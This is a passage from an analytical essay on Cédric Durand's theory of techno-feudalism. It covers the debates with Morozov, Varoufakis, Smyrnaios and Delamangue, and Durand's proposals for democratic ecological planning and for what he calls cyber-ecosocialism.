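The critic to whom Durand was replying was Evgeny Morozov, a writer on the politics of technology. Morozov, in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, published in early 2022, calls *Technoféodalisme* the most sustained attempt so far to work out the economics of the idea, and then rejects the idea. If the technology giants are idle rentiers, he asks, why do they spend so much? Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its research and development budget from 16.6 billion dollars in 2017 to 27.5 billion in 2020. Amazon spent 42.7 billion in 2020 and employed more than a million people. (Amazon's figure is for "technology and content", which also includes the running of existing systems, so it overstates research.)

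Morozov makes a more original point by comparing Google with Spotify, which sells access to music and had paid some 10 billion dollars for licences by 2018. Google sells advertisers access to people who come for its search results, but pays nothing to most of the publishers whose pages it indexes. In his view, this explains its profits better than its hoard of personal data does. The pages still belong to their publishers, and another rich company could index them too, so Google is a capitalist producer with an unusually cheap raw material. He adds that even a fully automated firm earns profit in Marx's sense, although the surplus comes from workers elsewhere.

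He also argues that the large platforms hold relatively fewer intangible assets than they did ten or fifteen years earlier. This is his weakest evidence, because under accounting rules most data and software that a firm develops for itself do not appear on its balance sheet.

These points reflect an old dispute among Marxists over how to define capitalism. The historian Robert Brenner defined it by competition, which forces firms to innovate to survive. By this definition, firms that profit through capture are a departure from capitalism. Morozov prefers a broader definition, closer to that of the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein, who held that wealth under capitalism has always been taken by force and political power as well as through wage labour. On that view, the platforms are nothing new. Morozov also complains that Durand barely discusses the American state, whose military spending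 and diplomacy helped Silicon Valley to grow. The complaint is fair to the book but less so to the article with Milberg, which describes how American industries got their government to threaten poorer countries with trade sanctions unless they tightened their patent and copyright laws.

### How far the reply succeeds

Durand accepts much of this. He writes that digital markets can be contested, and recalls that MySpace was the most visited website in the United States in 2006, before Facebook overtook it. He also accepts that technology firms invest heavily, but argues that they do so to build up control over knowledge and users, and that the cables and data centres are part of that control. He adds that people mostly use platforms for access, without buying anything, so the income resembles a fee or tax on their activity.

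This answers the charge that a rentier would not bother to invest, since a lord might also build a bridge to collect tolls on it. But if low investment shows a retreat from production and high investment shows an advance in predation, the level of investment cannot count as evidence for or against the theory. The theory needs another test, and the surge of spending on AI data centres since then has made this more urgent. One possible test is whether prices and fees stay high after a platform has recovered its costs. Durand does not propose such a test, and he concedes that adequate statistics on intellectual monopoly do not yet exist.

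Durand turns instead to the economy as a whole, starting again from the long decline in investment. The richest 1 per cent in North America received 10.8 per cent of income in 1980 and 19.4 per cent in 2020. Among American companies, those at the 90th percentile earned 2.1 times the median profit in the 1970s and more than six times by 2017. These trends are real, but most of them began long before Google existed, and Durand himself says globalisation and finance also contribute to them.

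Durand mentions that the gap between the most profitable firms and the rest disappears when researchers count financial and intangible assets as well as physical ones, which seems to hurt his case. But the result does not settle whether the profits are rent, because the price of an asset can already include the rent it will bring in, as with fictitious capital. If a platform pays 200 million dollars for a start-up whose patents will bring in 10 million a year, its accounts will show an ordinary return of 5 per cent, even if the whole 10 million is rent.

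Durand does not really answer Morozov's point about indexing. He treats Google's income as a toll on users, but advertisers pay it, and he does not show that they pay more than they would if several search engines shared the market. He leaves open whether capitalism has already given way to something else. He writes that the system will have changed once appropriation exceeds capitalist exploitation. This criterion is clear in principle, but applying it requires separating rent from profit in company accounts.

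Durand also invokes Pascal's wager, arguing that nothing is lost by exploring the hypothesis if it turns out to be wrong. But a mistaken diagnosis can do harm if it leads people to fight monopolists when the trouble lies with capitalism in general. The economist and philosopher Frédéric Lordon raised this worry in 2025, after Morozov had renewed his attack in *Le Monde diplomatique*. Durand answered both in *Où le numérique nous emmène-t-il ?* ("Where is digital technology taking us?"), again pointing to the state of the wider economy.

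### Varoufakis and Smyrnaios

Many English-speaking readers know the term from Yanis Varoufakis, the economist and former Greek finance minister, whose book on the subject came out in 2023. He argues that capitalism is already gone and that the owners of "cloud capital" now draw rents from "digital serfs". Durand, who published three years earlier, asks whether such a change is happening and does not treat users as the producers of the surplus. Lovink (2024), in *Technofeudalism reviewed by Geert Lovink*, remarks that Varoufakis has no interest in debating others who have proposed similar ideas.

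The media scholar Nikos Smyrnaios (2026) considers Durand's version the more rigorous of the two, but would replace both. In *Beyond techno-feudalism*, he accepts that rent has grown at the expense of productive investment and proposes to call the new order "digital imperialism". He builds on Herbert Schiller, who argued in the late 1960s that the media and information industries were the economic core of American power abroad. The concept has five parts: monopoly, a reshaped oligarchy, the state and its military ties with technology firms, rivalry between capitalist powers, and the platforms' hold over public debate.

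Smyrnaios thus centres his analysis on the state, which Morozov had found missing from *Technoféodalisme*. This also makes it easier to explain the contest between American and Chinese firms, which Durand's image of separate digital estates tends to obscure. But Durand could accept this framework and keep his analysis of rent. A company can profit from patents and captive users and still rely on a powerful government to protect them abroad, as American software and drug companies did when they pressed for stricter patent and copyright rules in the 1980s and 1990s.

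## Planning, digital technology and AI: his work and positions since 2020

A government can split up or regulate the few digital firms that profit by controlling the systems through which everybody else coordinates, but Durand is more interested in taking over the coordination itself. He and Keucheyan argued for this in *Planifier à l'âge des algorithmes* (2019) ("Planning in the age of algorithms"), a year before *Technoféodalisme*, his attack on the platforms, came out.

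### Planning after the Soviet Union

Durand and Keucheyan define planning as political control over what an economy produces, exercised before firms make their decisions rather than through market regulation afterwards. In *Pós-capitalismo na era do algoritmo (1)* (2019), the article's Portuguese translation, they note that many energy engineers already plan without using the word. The French association négaWatt, for instance, works out how transport, farming, building and energy would have to change for France to reach zero emissions by 2050, and combines the results into one roadmap. It calculates in energy, land and tonnes of carbon dioxide rather than money, which would be misleading because wasting energy raises GDP.

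They credit Soviet planning with rapid industrialisation, amid tens of millions of deaths from famine, terror and war, and explain why it failed. Results differed so much from the plan that firms wasted materials and covered the gaps with informal deals, like those Durand had encountered in Russian steelworks. Prices were meant for bookkeeping, but managers and officials haggled over them, and money continued to guide production. Consumers faced permanent shortages, and without democracy they could not stop the state from putting weapons first.

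Soviet economists proposed automating economic planning in the 1950s and 1960s, but computers were too weak and officials feared for their jobs. In Chile, Salvador Allende's government began Cybersyn, a network meant to combine real-time central management with workers' self-management. Pinochet's coup ended the project. In *Planifier à l'âge des algorithmes*, Durand and Keucheyan argue that the internet, algorithms and big data could now resolve what the abstract calls "some of the main deficiencies" of planning. Better computers would help planners allocate steel among factories, but they would not help citizens whose government chooses to produce tanks instead of shoes.

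### *Comment bifurquer*

The phrase "ecological planning" meanwhile entered French politics. Azam (2023) points out in *Planification écologique* that La France insoumise included it in its 2017 and 2022 programmes. In the summer of 2022, the government set up a secretariat for it. Durand and Keucheyan were unimpressed. Their article for *Le Monde* that June had the English title *Planning without political constraint imposed on economic actors is not real planning* (2022). Durand then worked with Elena Hofferberth and Matthias Schmelzer on *Planning beyond growth* (2023), which sketches planning at several nested levels. In 2024, he and Keucheyan published *Comment bifurquer* ("How to change course").

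The book opposes what it calls green neo-industrialism, the policy of attracting private money to low-carbon industry with subsidies, public orders and guaranteed loans. The best-known case is the American Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. According to Goron's review of the book, *Vers le plan vert* (2024), Durand and Keucheyan object that firms take the money and still decide how the transition happens. Carmakers in Europe and the United States, for example, have received generous support while protecting their most profitable business, large cars with combustion engines.

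They also reject putting a price on nature, since it suggests that a machine can replace an ecosystem of equal value. In *La planification écologique et le problème de la connaissance*, the slides for a lecture in Montreal, Durand (2024) adds that a carbon tax either does little or hits households and firms so hard that it causes a slump, because they cannot change their habits and equipment quickly. This dilemma is too simple, because a government can raise the tax slowly and return the revenue, as British Columbia did from 2008.

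In place of prices, *Comment bifurquer* proposes a sequence of institutions:

1. Local assemblies debate what people need, with scientific information about ecological limits in front of them.
2. Commissions that bring together different interests turn the results into a draft plan.
3. The National Assembly votes on it.
4. The same bodies, which the book calls "post-growth commissions", use budgets and regulation to carry it out.

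Durand and Keucheyan borrow from French planning after 1945 and Chinese planning since the 1970s. In both, proposals went back and forth between levels of government. The Montreal lecture adds economic tools: public ownership of strategic industries, taxes on high profits, control of credit, and free or subsidised services for basic needs.

### Accounts for a river

The plan depends on ecological accounting, which Durand takes partly from CARE, a method that French researchers developed for companies. CARE lists what an organisation takes from its surroundings and what it discharges, and estimates what it would cost to keep the ecosystem intact.

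For example, an invented paper mill earns 2 million euros a year and uses water from a river. Ecologists determine how much water the river must keep and how clean it must be. To respect these limits, the mill spends 600,000 euros a year on filters and recycling. It enters that sum as a cost before declaring any profit, so its profit falls to 1.4 million. If respecting the limits cost 2.5 million, the mill would make a loss and have to change its process or close. Under a pollution tax, it could have paid the tax and kept the same process.

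Durand wants a central information system to combine the accounts of all the firms, public bodies and households that share an ecosystem, because one user's accounts do not show whether their combined use is safe. If a river can spare 100 units of water and three mills take 40 each, they exceed the limit by 20, though each takes less than half of what is available. Since polluters may understate their pollution, he would check them by satellite. He cites a service that observes more than 200,000 industrial sites a year and has found plants emitting three to ten times more methane than they declare. He also notes that the leading satellite-image company, Planet Labs, has ties to Google and Amazon, so planners would at first have to buy from the system they want to escape.

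A second calculation links the industries. Economists since Wassily Leontief have written it as x = Ax + d, where x is the total output of each industry, A is the amount of each product needed to make one unit of each product, and d is what remains for final use. Suppose a unit of steel takes 0.2 units of electricity to make, and a unit of electricity takes 0.1 units of steel. To leave 100 units of electricity and 50 of steel for final use, the country must produce about 112 of electricity and 61 of steel. If its power stations can produce only 105, the country cannot meet both targets. It can keep the 50 units of steel and cut electricity for final use to about 93, or keep the 100 units of electricity and cut steel for final use to 14.5.

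The matrix does not show which plan is better. Durand would leave that choice to a democratic decision, after experts have ruled out the plans that cannot work.

### How much can a planner know?

Friedrich Hayek argued that no authority can gather what millions of people know about their own circumstances, and that prices make use of this knowledge without anyone collecting it. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1967 that a computer could solve the equations of an economy in less than a second. Durand accepts that the computing problem is solved, and cites work suggesting that China has enough computing power to plan its economy. But he thinks Lange's answer is insufficient, because people also have to decide what they want the economy to do.

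Durand draws on Otto Neurath, the Austrian philosopher who proposed planning in physical quantities and agreed with Hayek that complete knowledge is an illusion. He also draws on the philosopher John O'Neill, who argues that expert knowledge cannot be fully dispersed, just as local knowledge cannot be fully centralised. For example, shoppers do not learn from the price of bread how fertiliser is affecting a river.

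This is a good reply to the claim that markets know best about everything, but it deals less well with costs. The 0.2 in the example above is known only because somebody has run a steelworks, and firms lower such figures by trying things a plan would not have included. An assembly can say that a town needs a clinic, but it is badly placed to find a cheaper way of making steel. Durand would keep several forms of ownership and some independence for producers, which leaves room for experiments, but he says little about how a firm would be rewarded for a successful one.

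Durand and Keucheyan warn against a "dictatorship over needs", the Hungarian philosopher Ágnes Heller's description of Soviet rule, under which officials decided what people should want. Pierre Khalfa, reviewing their book for the campaign group Attac France, was therefore surprised that it recommends fixed norms, such as one computer per household, whether for a student living alone or a family of six. Khalfa reads this norm as binding, though it could be a suggestion that the assemblies would be free to reject.

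Goron notes that the book does not address feasibility directly. It does acknowledge that the transition would require both a "special period" of reduced consumption, with no social class exempt, and a political force able to win over much of the population.

### A century of corporate planning

Big companies already plan, which Bensussan, Durand and Rikap (2022) define in *Corporate planning* as allocating resources in advance to reach a goal. They argue that the plan often extends beyond the company. For example, a supplier may own its machines while a larger firm that controls the designs and data decides what they make. They apply the same idea to research at Amazon, which sets the general direction, leaves much of the risk to partners and collects most of the rents.

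In *Hundred years of corporate planning*, Bensussan, Durand and Rikap (2025) trace planning through the *Harvard Business Review* from its first year, 1922, to 2021. They use text mining, which finds patterns in large amounts of text, and network analysis, which maps connections. They conclude that planning is at least as important to today's intellectual monopolies as it was to the integrated industrial corporations of the last century. Planning has changed in its purpose, its tools, the kind of knowledge managers rely on and how far ahead they plan.

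The *Harvard Business Review* is a good source for what management writers thought executives should care about, but a poorer one for what executives did, especially in small firms. Even so, the study makes it hard to argue that large-scale planning ended with the Soviet Union.

Planning for a whole society would differ from planning at Walmart, which has one overriding aim, profit, and can look up the market price of almost anything it buys. A democratic plan would have many aims and would set aside some of those prices. The three authors said in 2022 that corporate planning could help to revive socialist or ecological planning, but that turning monopolised knowledge and data to this use "requires political mediations", a phrase that understates how large the political conflict would be.

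### Cyber-ecosocialism

Durand has taken part in that fight through his chair at the Institut La Boétie. The institute hosted an event on his book *Faut-il se passer du numérique pour sauver la planète ?* (2025), "Must we do without digital technology to save the planet?". At the event, Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the leader of La France insoumise, called Durand "one of the key intellectual references" for its thinking.

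Polity published *Beyond Techno-Feudalism: The Path to Cyber-Ecosocialism* in October 2026. It is most likely an expanded translation of the French book. Williams (2026), in *Book review*, says it grew out of lectures for the Institut La Boétie, and its closing defence of techno-feudalism covers the same ground as Durand's late 2025 reply to Morozov. The link to the French book is still an inference, because the publisher's description, reproduced in INDEP's *New Book by Cédric Durand on Cyber-Ecosocialism and Ecological Planning* (2026), mentions no French original.

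Cyber-ecosocialism is Durand's name for a planned, ecological socialism that uses digital technology. He places it between two camps on the left. Some advocates of degrowth think capitalist technology exists to control workers and should largely be abandoned. Eco-modernist socialists think the problem is who owns it, and that a socialist society could choose substantial economic growth. In the Montreal lecture, Durand agrees with the first camp that large technical systems take something away from the people who work in them. He would still keep these systems, because dismantling them would mean losing their productive power. But he would use them only for democratically approved purposes, and within limits that protect personal autonomy and nature.

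The French title emphasises the ecological cost of computing. According to Polity's summary, digital technology can be redeployed to tackle the ecological crisis, but a data centre uses the same amount of electricity whatever its purpose. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres took about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024 and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. By Durand's own method, computing should be assessed in the same way as the paper mill. The Montreal slides do not do this, and present satellites and algorithms as instruments for measuring other activities. The norm of one computer per household in *Comment bifurquer* limits digital consumption but would do little about data centres.

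Williams, who writes about the environment, agrees with Durand that society should use AI for common ends and that this requires planning. He complains that *Beyond Techno-Feudalism* gives little idea of what a cyber-ecosocialist future would look like, and he thinks the name will put people off. Readers of French can find a fuller account of such a future in *Comment bifurquer*.

### What he says about AI

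In *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?* (2025), the English version of his reply to Morozov and Lordon, Durand describes the AI boom as a race for "the equipment of capture": data centres, satellite networks and cloud marketplaces. Most data end up in this equipment, and firms use it to coordinate a growing part of economic life, so its owners can charge everyone else.

He expects this to hold back the wider economy because other industries pay more for digital services, which worsens their prospects for profit and leads them to invest less. As evidence, he shows that net private investment in the euro area, Britain and the United States collapsed after 2008 and never fully recovered, and he says productivity growth has fallen "markedly and continuously" since the mid-1990s.

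The American figures do not fit that last claim. American productivity growth sped up in the decade after 1995, slowed to an average of about 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019, and has since revived. Europe's weaker productivity fits the claim better. But the totals do not show, in either case, that digital fees caused other firms to invest less, and Durand concedes that inequality, finance and government policy matter too. His statement that the figures are "enough to invalidate" Morozov's argument is too strong.

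Durand cites Morozov's figure of 320 billion dollars for what Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025. He also calls the boom a "wave of speculation", which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a secure toll, since some of the data centres may never earn back what they cost.

On labour, Durand returns to the Marxist economist Ernest Mandel, who expected in the 1970s that automation would spread to intellectual work and hoped this would prepare the way for socialism. Durand thinks generative AI is proving Mandel right about automation, but fears people will lose their independence at work and then in the rest of their lives. He gives no employment figures to support either point.

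Durand calls the position of countries that rely on American technology "a new kind of colonisation". In the United States, he sees private firms taking over the work of government, for example through Palantir's contracts and company plans to issue private digital currencies. He thinks China is on another path, because the Communist Party keeps technology firms under control. American export controls support his view of technological dependence but count somewhat against his view that firms are absorbing the American state. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, including chips made by Nvidia. Neither Chinese customers nor Nvidia had a say in the decision, so Washington could evidently still give orders to a technology firm. Durand's examples, however, date from 2025, under an administration that he sees as removing every obstacle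 to Big Tech.

The essay is about the power of the companies that own AI systems. It does not discuss AI's energy consumption, AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend) or the risk that AI might cause a catastrophe, and readers cannot infer from this what Durand thinks about these dangers.

### Delamangue and the choice of allies

The English edition of *Technoféodalisme* calls for an "anti-techno-feudal front" that would include businesses in conflict with the technology giants and combine protection for domestic digital industries with cooperation between countries. In the 2025 book, Durand adds that if a state cannot nationalise the giants, it should at least have representatives on their boards. Mélenchon has proposed a similar "non-aligned movement of the digital age" in which states would develop alternatives to Big Tech together.

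Delamangue (2026), in *Mélenchon and Technofeudalism*, attacks this strategy from the revolutionary left. He writes for a journal associated with Révolution Permanente, a party that came out of the NPA, Durand's former party. In his view, Durand and Mélenchon replace the conflict between workers and employers with one between users and the owners of networks. Almost everyone is a user, he argues, including the head of a luxury-goods group, so the left ends up allied with national capitalists and postpones the struggle against capitalism. He compares this to the French Communist Party's campaign against monopolies in the 1970s, and adds that a capitalist state will not be a neutral partner, because it depends on capital accumulation.

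Part of the criticism does not apply to Durand, who still traces the surplus to wage labour. Delamangue attributes to techno-feudalism in general a view closer to Varoufakis's. This error does not affect the objection to the alliance.

Durand had already given a partial answer in his reply to Morozov, before Delamangue's article appeared. He argued that unless someone quickly counters the technology giants' monopoly on knowledge and coordination, public institutions will lose their relevance and the anti-capitalist left will no longer have a strategy to pursue. If he is right, it makes sense to deal with the giants first and to accept help from anyone who offers it.

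But the allies would also have to accept the rest of his programme. A European carmaker or supermarket chain might gladly join a campaign for cheaper cloud services. The programme in *Comment bifurquer* would then subject the firm's investments to a public plan, tax its high profits and perhaps close some of its plants. It is hard to see why the firm would stay in the coalition until then.
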